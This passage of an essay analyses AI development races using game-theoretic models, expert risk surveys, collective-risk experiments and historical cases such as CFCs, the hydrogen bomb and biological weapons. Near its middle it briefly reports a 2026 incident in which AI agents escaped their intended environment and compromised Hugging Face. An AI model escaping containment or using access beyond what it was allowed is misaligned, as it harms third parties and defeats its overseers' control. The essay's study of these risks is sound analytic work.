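Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe does not restrain rivals, while Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher risk does. The models differ mainly in whether a firm or state can respond to its rival's move. In Tan's model, the winner takes the whole prize in one step, and the loser cannot respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lead grows gradually, and the rival can start racing as soon as it sees the other pulling ahead.

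The gap between the models narrows as progress becomes harder to observe. With an extremely long deployment lag, a firm that speeds up will not face a response for years, which is close to Tan's assumption. Pacing then lasts only if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff.

Players also give up less by waiting in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Tan's. Firms that pace keep developing and their profits keep growing, while Tan's states earn nothing until one of them deploys. A frontrunner in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also remove the danger by slowing down, whereas if a state holds back in Tan's model, the danger depends entirely on its rival.

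Gradual competition better describes companies whose leads last a few months and bring mostly extra sales. Tan's model fits a state that believes the next system will settle the contest for good. The same race could therefore look like gradual competition to a company's finance department and like Tan's model to a defence ministry.

### How high the risk must be before profit restrains firms

Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs are differences between growth rates, so they are higher in faster-growing industries. The table assumes that safety research advances at half speed and that a rival's progress cancels half of what a firm gains from its own progress.

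| Yearly profit growth if both race | Yearly profit growth if both pace | Yearly risk at which pacing becomes possible | Yearly risk at which racing stops being stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 100% | 41% | 29% | 50% |
| 200% | 73% | 42% | 67% |

If racing doubles profits every year, two firms that care only about profit will race even if doing so carries a 25 percent yearly risk of a disaster that would destroy them both. Five years of racing would give them a 76 percent chance of being destroyed. A person with 40 years to live would rarely accept that risk for money alone.

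The table probably overstates how much risk real firms would accept, because it assumes that rapid growth never ends. The value of such growth is finite only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate of profits in a race. If profits double each year, the discount rate must exceed about 69 percent. No industry doubles its profits forever, and a firm that expects growth to level off has less to gain by reaching the plateau early.

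Suppose two firms can double their profits three times before growth stops. If they race, this takes three years, but they are in danger for six, until safety research catches up. If they pace themselves, it takes six years and there is no danger. At a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing is more profitable for both once the yearly risk of racing exceeds about 3 percent, which amounts to a 17 percent chance of disaster over the six years. If the doubling never ended, the threshold would be 29 percent a year. A firm that hoped to keep a lasting lead over its rival might still race when the risk was above the threshold.

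## How different beliefs about the danger change the choice

Firms and governments respond to the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, two firms can keep each other pacing if the hazard of racing is between 0.5 and 1.0 a year. Suppose the true hazard is 0.9, but one firm believes it is 0.3. That firm will race whatever its rival does. The better-informed firm expects this, so it is better off racing too.

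### One optimist among many

The more actors there are, the likelier it is that one of them is too optimistic. If each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 41 percent. In general, for N actors who each err with probability p, it is

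1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Even if nobody is reckless or biased and the average judgement is correct, the most optimistic actor decides what happens. Their examples include Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have released rabbits in Australia. He released a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

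With 24 developers instead of five, the chance that somebody goes ahead would be 92 percent. Experts disagree about how many developers there will be. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR surveyed 350 experts about AI's future*, 46 percent of respondents expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens.

The actors in this model all want what is best for everyone. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that selfish actors can go wrong either because their interests conflict with the common good or because they misjudge their own interests. A developer whose system kills everyone, including the developer, may have misjudged its own interests.

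The curse also affects agreements to hold back, because one actor can spoil a project that needs everyone. A pause might benefit all five developers but work only if all of them join. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking the pause unnecessary, it fails 41 percent of the time.

These figures change if the developers make the same mistakes. If all five relied on one flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and somebody would go ahead only 10 percent of the time. Real developers read much of the same research but also run their own tests, so the true figure probably lies between 10 and 41 percent. But voting can't correct shared errors. If the five agreed to follow the majority, they would wrongly go ahead less than 1 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but still 10 percent of the time if their errors were identical.

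A developer can also allow for the curse without consulting anyone, by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates how much this helps. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and each developer judges correctly 90 percent of the time. By the post's formula, a developer that thinks the project is good should go ahead only about half the time. The chance that somebody launches a bad project then falls from 41 to 23 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that nobody launches a good one.

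This correction works less well in a race. A rival's inaction is evidence of danger only if the rival could have launched and chose not to. The calculation also assumes that it doesn't matter who launches, but a developer in a race may lose the prize by waiting.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that dissidents have produced much progress, but suggest that people may remember dissidents' successes better than their failures. Past successes are also weak evidence about a technology that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to remember that kind of failure.

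### Who ends up building the technology

People who think a technology is safe are more likely to build it, invest in it and stay at a firm that develops it, so developers are not a random sample of people with an opinion about the danger. Bostrom and colleagues notice a similar problem with voting. A vote among the actors able to launch a project would leave out those who lack the means only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea.

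A firm could become more optimistic as people leave, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose half the staff put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and half at 20 percent, and that 5 percent of the optimists and 20 percent of the pessimists leave each year. After five years without new hires, optimists would make up 70 percent of the staff, and the average estimate would have fallen from 10.5 to 6.7 percent.

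The evidence that this happens in AI is thin. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which researchers who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, but the survey doesn't show who goes on to build the systems. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, which fits the idea that worried people leave. But in posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

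Many people who worry about AI stay at the companies building it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It also said that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. The companies may therefore attract people who think the technology is dangerous but would rather build it than leave it to others.

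### The developer that thinks itself safest

That belief gives a developer an extra reason to race. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives its size by letting a developer think its own system safer than its rival's. Let s be the chance that the developer's own system is safe, r the chance that its rival's is, and D the loss from a catastrophe. The developer then expects to lose (1 − s) × D from a catastrophe if it deploys first and (1 − r) × D if it comes second, so the two losses no longer cancel out. With V as the prize and I as the cost of deployment, the advantage of deploying first is

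s × V − I + D × (s − r).

The last term is new, and it is proportional to D. Suppose that V is 10, I is 1 and D is 100, and that a developer thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent. The advantage of deploying first is then 17, compared with 7 without the new term. If D were 1,000, the advantage would be 107. The developer would then prefer deploying first to coming second even if there were no prize and it thought its system only 0.2 percentage points more likely to be safe.

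Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and describes it as a moral imperative. But D is the developer's own loss, so an entirely selfish developer would have this motive too. Among developers that believe they are safer than their rivals, those that most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

The motive matters only if the rival might deploy. In the contest described earlier, both sides can also wait, so each has to judge how likely the other is to wait. The table shows how high that likelihood must be for waiting to be the better choice, with the same prize and cost.

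| Loss from a catastrophe (D) | Both systems 80% safe | Own system 80% safe, rival's 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 78% | 85% |
| 100 | 21% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 22% |

A larger catastrophe still favours waiting, but less strongly. In the last column, the required confidence never falls below 20 percent, however large the catastrophe.

If five rival developers each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. Suppose two developers' systems are both 75 percent safe, but each developer thinks its own is 80 percent safe and the other's is 70 percent safe. Each rushes to deploy first because it thinks the other's system is more dangerous, although it makes no difference to safety which of them wins. The unilateralist's curse also applies here, since the developer that most overrates its own precautions has the strongest motive to deploy first.

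Tan cites the stated reasons of three company heads as evidence that developers think this way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that being at the frontier gives his firm leverage over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI described American-led AI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Altman's argument is more about who should hold power than about whose system is safer. All three had commercial reasons to say this, so their statements are weak evidence of what they believe.

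### When a careful frontrunner would help

Amodei's argument has some merit, because a careful developer in the lead could raise standards for everyone by showing that precautions are affordable or by helping to write the rules. Whether joining the race reduces the danger depends on how it changes the race. Suppose that a rival would launch at a 20 percent risk if the careful developer stayed out. If the careful developer joins, it would launch at 15 percent, but the added competition would lead the rival to accept 25 percent. Joining then lowers the overall risk only if the careful developer wins more than half the time. But if the rival instead copied its precautions and launched at 18 percent, joining would reduce the risk even if the careful developer never won.

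The argument holds only if the developer is safer than its rivals and stays safer when they catch up. It must also win often enough, or have its precautions copied widely enough, to outweigh the haste it adds to the race. A developer that wants the prize has an incentive to believe it meets these conditions.

A safe launch may not end the danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that several independent catastrophes are possible, some of them long after the first human-level AI. Someone might deliberately misuse a system that its makers fully control. Evidence that AI is unlikely to escape control could make catastrophic misuse more probable. A developer that counts only the risk of losing control will therefore overestimate how much safer it would be after winning.

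### What researchers and company leaders believe

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities. That paper's researchers asked a similar question of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. This figure is probably so high in large part because worried people chose to attend.

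The wording of the 2023 question limits what the answers show, because it set no date and combined extinction with a permanent loss of power. A developer needs to know how dangerous the next system would be and how much a year's delay would help, but the question covered neither. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the question's framing. For Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and found much less concern about extinction. The two results are compatible, since someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation.

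Individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI range from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which warns that people define "doom" differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in March 2026 implied a risk of about 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction or near-extinction by 2100.

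Company leaders have given higher estimates of the risk than the typical researcher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes roughly the same range to Altman and Musk, and notes that all three keep developing AI. Their choice may be consistent with their estimates, because by Bostrom's figures a selfish person who expected AI to greatly extend their life could accept such a risk.

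Several researchers spoke out after Coxon's resignation. One at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10 percent (McGreevy 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). People who volunteer such figures are probably more worried than their colleagues. In a broader survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development at the frontier (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

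A majority that favours slowing down may achieve little if the minority can build the technology alone. At least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 percent or less. If five developers held the views of five randomly chosen respondents, the chance that at least one of them put the risk that low would be about 97 percent.

### Whether an accident would bring beliefs together

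Some of the disagreement may come from ignorance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Better information might therefore reduce the disagreement, and so might a serious accident, which would be hard to ignore.

Even people who interpret an accident in the same way may end up further apart in their estimates of the danger. Suppose an accident is five times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. After one accident, someone who saw a 1 percent chance of danger should raise that estimate to about 5 percent, while someone who began at 30 percent should move to 68 percent. The gap between them grows from 29 to 63 percentage points. After three such accidents, they would be at 56 and 98 percent. Repeated accidents would eventually bring their estimates together, provided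 both people survived.

People will also interpret the accident differently. One engineer may see it as proof that nobody can control such systems, while another sees a bug that is now fixed. Bostrom and colleagues observe that disagreements often persist after everyone has seen the relevant facts and discussed them. Developers rarely start from the same assumptions. If they did, and were perfectly rational and knew each other's conclusions, in theory they would have to agree.

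An accident could also make each developer more afraid of its rivals. When D rises from 40 to 100 in the earlier table, the confidence a developer needs before it waits falls from 85 to 40 percent. It would fall only to 51 percent if the accident also convinced each developer that its rival's system was only 60 percent safe. The accident would still help, but less than if the developers trusted each other's precautions. Tan, whose model assumes a rival that will deploy, thinks an accident would help only if it led governments to impose liability or make the winner share the prize.

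Greater fear can also make people less patient. Tan cites a model by Growiec and Prettner in which people who think extinction is more likely discount the future more heavily, and so invest less in preventing extinction.

A real accident had mixed effects in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to stay in and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official who said "We can't pause", because China would not. That objection is about what China will do rather than how dangerous AI is, so an accident would resolve it only if it also changed what US officials expected China to do.

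## What experiments and earlier technologies show

Models can show what selfish actors should do if they expect a rival to cooperate or to race, but not what people do when they are unsure how others will act. Researchers have studied this by giving people real money and letting them spend some of it to protect their group from a loss.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a joint fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study that repeated the experiment, describes the rules.

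A fair share of the target was €20 each. The table compares what a player could expect to keep with how the groups did.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, selfish players should keep their money, so the failures at that level are unsurprising. At 90 percent the players were in a trust game, where each did better to pay if the others were paying, but nobody could reach the target alone. Half of these groups still failed, although success would have left every member five times better off than if nobody had paid. The players could see one another's payments but could not make promises. They may also have had an unselfish reason to pay, because the money from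 successful groups bought a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) varied what players in a group game knew about the danger they faced. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

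Ten groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. If each of the ten players bought 15 chips, each spent €6, earned €7.50 and avoided the loss. A player who bought none while the others bought 15 each would save €6 but earn 75 cents less and lose €15. Keeping the pledge was therefore in a player's own interest as long as the others kept theirs. Eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster, and the other two failed because a single player in each bought far fewer chips than promised. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them avoided it.

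The remaining 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Adding the 5 cents each player earned per chip, a buyer paid €1 for a chip and got back only 20 cents, while the group as a whole gained €2. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma, and none of the 20 groups avoided the disaster. The players had proposed targets of about 167 chips on average, but their groups bought fewer than 80, below even the lowest possible threshold.

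About four fifths of the players in these groups bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent where the threshold was known. Players mostly kept their promises when breaking one would bring on the disaster, but not when it would only make the disaster slightly more likely. The groups that knew the threshold needed no outside authority to keep their promises, which Hume's farmers could not do.

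The result is discouraging for advanced AI, because nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold lies. If each firm instead thinks that one more step beyond the safest level adds only a little risk, both have a reason to take it. Better evidence about how bad a catastrophe would be may not help much, since players who were unsure of the size of the loss cooperated just as well as those who knew it.

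Better evidence about where the danger begins could help, but only if it is precise enough. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by the same researchers, predicted that groups would succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide. The experiments supported this, and behaviour changed sharply around the width separating the two cases. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, a selfish player gains from buying the last expensive chip only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide, for example from 143 to 157. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would still leave the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

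Groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face only gradual harm, though often not enough to avoid disaster, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 paper that reviews later experiments.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt about the game and its prospects. The messages encouraged cooperative players to keep contributing when their group was behind, but had no effect on committed free riders. For selfish actors, then, talk is useful mainly when it helps them coordinate on something each already wants.

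### An experiment with two racing companies

None of these players could gain by being first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which players could, using the game from the evolutionary model described in the section on precaution. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either "Safe", which moved them one step forward, or "Unsafe", which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps by the end won a prize worth £2.

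Only the winner risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent version and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two. The evolutionary model had predicted about 99, 98 and 2 percent, respectively. People were much more careful than predicted when the risk was low and much less careful when it was very high.

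Self-interest doesn't explain this pattern well. In the simplified game described earlier, where each player is always safe or always unsafe, a selfish player facing a 10 percent risk does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, yet people chose Safe more than a third of the time. At 60 and 90 percent it is a trust game, where a selfish player's best choice depends on what the rival is likely to do. At 60 percent, such a player should choose Safe only if at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too, while at 90 percent, being 3 percent sure is enough. But people behaved almost identically at these two risk levels. Before collecting the data, the researchers had registered a prediction that the higher risk would make players more careful.

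They had also expected people who liked gambling to choose Unsafe more often, but found no clear sign of it. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise found that attitudes to risk made no noticeable difference.

The rival's last move mattered much more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe, which is consistent with a trust game.

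The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Even that result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

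The game also gave players who had fallen behind an unusually good reason to be reckless. A player who was certain to lose could earn more money without risk by choosing Unsafe, whereas a shared catastrophe would harm the loser too.

### How far small stakes limit the lesson

Players in the race game could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed fee. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money. A "disaster" in these games means only that players receive less money from the experimenter. It's hard to know which way such small stakes distort behaviour. Someone who would never gamble with their life may gamble with £2 out of boredom, but someone may also cooperate out of politeness when it costs 50 cents and refuse when they would lose their company.

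Students also differ from the people who would decide about a dangerous technology. A chief executive has investors, a head of government has generals, and both can spend months studying a rival. Players in these games also knew the exact payoffs, but governments disagree about what the payoffs of a real technology would be.

The success rates therefore can't be used to predict how often countries or companies would cooperate. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups all played for similar sums and came from the same university, so the difference between 18 successes in 20 and none in 20 almost certainly came from what the players knew about the threshold. The effect could be weaker or stronger among governments, but there is no obvious reason for it to disappear, since it comes from the payoffs rather than anything peculiar to students.

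### What role-playing exercises add

Role-playing exercises involve more realistic decisions but no real stakes. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the future of AI, participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races made the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Sudden crises could change the direction of development.

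Players reach agreements and then struggle to keep them, as one would expect in a trust game with poor monitoring. But the game's designers decided how dangerous AI would be and how much cooperation would help, so if racing usually ends badly in the game, that may only reflect their belief that it does.

RAND's exercises show more clearly how beliefs affect advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants advise the US president. They first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

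Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought that AGI would give the first country an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They all had the same briefing and represented the same country, so their disagreement came from what they believed about the danger and the winner's advantage, which is broadly consistent with the models. However, the scenario fixed China's first move, so the exercise is poor evidence of how China would respond to American restraint.

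### Scientists who race to publish

Better evidence that competition lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. One score is resolution, the smallest distance between layers of a crystal that the data can reveal. Scientists can't manipulate it, and it doesn't depend on how interesting the protein is.

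Hill and Stein estimated how much attention each structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists could have known before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of this ranking, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams were 60 percent more likely to race each other for the promising structures. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical promising structure is worse than about three quarters of the unpromising ones.

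Hill and Stein tested whether scientists produced lower-quality structures for promising proteins because those proteins were harder to work on. Adjusting for complexity made little difference. They then looked at structural-genomics researchers, who have less reason to hurry. These researchers receive government money to map many different proteins, and only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in journals, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists'. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should fall just as much for their promising structures, but it fell less. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who were told that a project was highly competitive said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks.

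This strongly supports one claim of the racing models, that people give up care for speed when coming first matters. It is weaker evidence about whether they would do so at the risk of their own lives. A blurry protein structure rarely hurts its author, and another team can improve it later, whereas nobody could make that kind of repair after a catastrophe. Hill and Stein found that later work recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost of $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971.

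### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Governments and companies have faced similar choices with much larger stakes. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and stable gases, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs from any country thin the ozone layer everywhere, so all countries would share the harm.

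The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that making the cuts required by the Montreal Protocol would cost the country 21 billion dollars. The benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be 3,575 billion dollars if other countries took part and 1,373 billion if the United States acted alone, about 65 times the cost. The estimate ran to the year 2165, so many of the people it counted had not been born. But even if only a twentieth of the benefit from acting alone went to living Americans, their share would have been more than three times the cost. The United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before there was a treaty.

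Companies had different incentives. DuPont, the largest producer, made only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs, but any producer that stopped alone would have lost customers to competitors. Substitutes were also more expensive, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont resisted regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986. Limits on all producers would remove the advantage of continuing to sell CFCs and create demand for substitutes that DuPont was well placed to sell. DuPont is a borderline case because it wanted the law to bind it along with its rivals.

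British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Scientists had not yet proved its cause when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Governments acted on a serious possibility because doing so cost little. When stronger evidence came out the following March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

Poorer countries had less to gain, since many of their people faced a lower risk of skin cancer and wanted affordable refrigerators. China and India joined only after the richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that if the lost trade costs a country more than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to. The restrictions therefore turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust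 game.

Self-interest explains most of this outcome, though some countries and firms had an interest in restraint only after others had changed the payoffs. Cheating was also fairly easy to detect, because CFCs end up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

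### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody yet knew how to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years.

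They nevertheless advised unanimously against an all-out effort. Many of their reasons were moral, since the bomb would be suited mainly to killing civilians. But the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also made an argument that a purely selfish government could accept. They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. If a country broke the pledge, other countries could probably detect its tests, and the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. On this view, coming second would have done the United States little harm. It had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950, and the Soviet Union had a handful.

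President Truman decided otherwise on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. He asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. His question left out whether the Soviets would build one if the United States held back. Members of Congress and military leaders had also been pressing for the bomb, so refusing would have hurt him politically.

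Soviet scientists were already working on their own hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, one of its main designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, the Soviet Union would have raced whatever the United States did, and an American government unwilling to come second would have done best to race too. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and one comparable in design to the American device in November 1955.

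Self-interest can explain Truman's decision, but it could also have explained the opposite one. Fermi and Rabi had the same facts as Truman but disagreed with him about how bad it would be to come second. The physicist Herbert York, who directed an American weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for signs of Soviet progress without serious danger. That is easier to say in hindsight, since Truman could not know how long the Soviets would take.

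### Biological weapons before and after the ban

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, and President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. No treaty yet required this, and he did not make it conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. Officials believed the country was giving up little, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. If an enemy used them, the United States could respond with nuclear weapons.

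Restraint also had benefits. Biological weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, so American development threatened to show poorer countries how to acquire a weapon of mass destruction. The biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who made this argument to the government. The decision also brought Nixon some goodwill during the Vietnam War. Given these beliefs, restraint was the dominant strategy. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs could infect people over very large areas, but a country with a large nuclear arsenal did not need such weapons.

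The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Leading biologists told the government that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapons possible. The convention did not provide for inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

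In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons programme. Western intelligence agencies suspected the truth but learned the programme's real size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

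Soviet self-interest partly explains this, since the Soviets feared American cheating and hoped for a better weapon. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so by Nixon's reasoning it did not need biological ones. The programme was also secret, and a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. The programme may have benefited the soldiers and scientists who ran it more than the country, since they received money and status while the people of Sverdlovsk bore the risk.

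### Which differences mattered

The table compares the three cases as the governments involved saw them at the time.

| | CFCs | Hydrogen bomb | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did restraint pay for one country alone? | Yes for the United States, less so for poorer countries | Truman thought not | Yes for the United States; Soviet leaders thought not |
| Was there a substitute? | Yes, at a higher price | Atomic bombs, which critics considered enough | Nuclear weapons, on both sides |
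| Could others see cheating? | Yes, by measuring the air | Tests probably, design work hardly | Hardly at all |
| Was the technology worth having? | Useful but replaceable | Truman thought so | Not to Nixon; Soviet leaders thought so |

The United States restricted CFC spray cans and gave up biological weapons on its own, when it believed that doing so was in its interest whatever other countries did. It did not need inspections because it was not relying on other countries to do the same. Restraint is also the best choice whatever others do in Grace's "suicide race", but there the reason is that building the technology is suicidal, whereas Nixon gave up biological weapons because they were of little use.

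Substitutes made restraint easier but did not guarantee it. Both superpowers could rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones, but only the United States gave up its biological weapons. The ability to detect cheating was not enough either. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could detect a Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but this did not persuade Truman, who expected the Soviets to go ahead. Detection works best when it comes early enough for the other side to respond and the other side has a way to do so. Countries could measure emissions and restrict trade under the Montreal Protocol, but the United States could do little about suspected violations of the Biological Weapons Convention.

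In all three cases, governments also judged whether the technology was worth having before they asked whether rivals would give it up. People who expect advanced AI to cure ageing or decide wars will value it more than Nixon valued germ weapons. But none of these governments thought that merely developing the technology might kill its own leaders. A government that believed this about AI would have a stronger selfish reason for restraint than Truman or Nixon had, and none of these cases shows how it would act.

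### Why the choice of cases can mislead

Famous cases are a biased sample. Arms races and treaties leave many records, while a technology that people considered and dropped may leave only a few memos. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, for example, the United States tested weapons meant to scatter radioactive material, but few people remember this because the country then lost interest in them.

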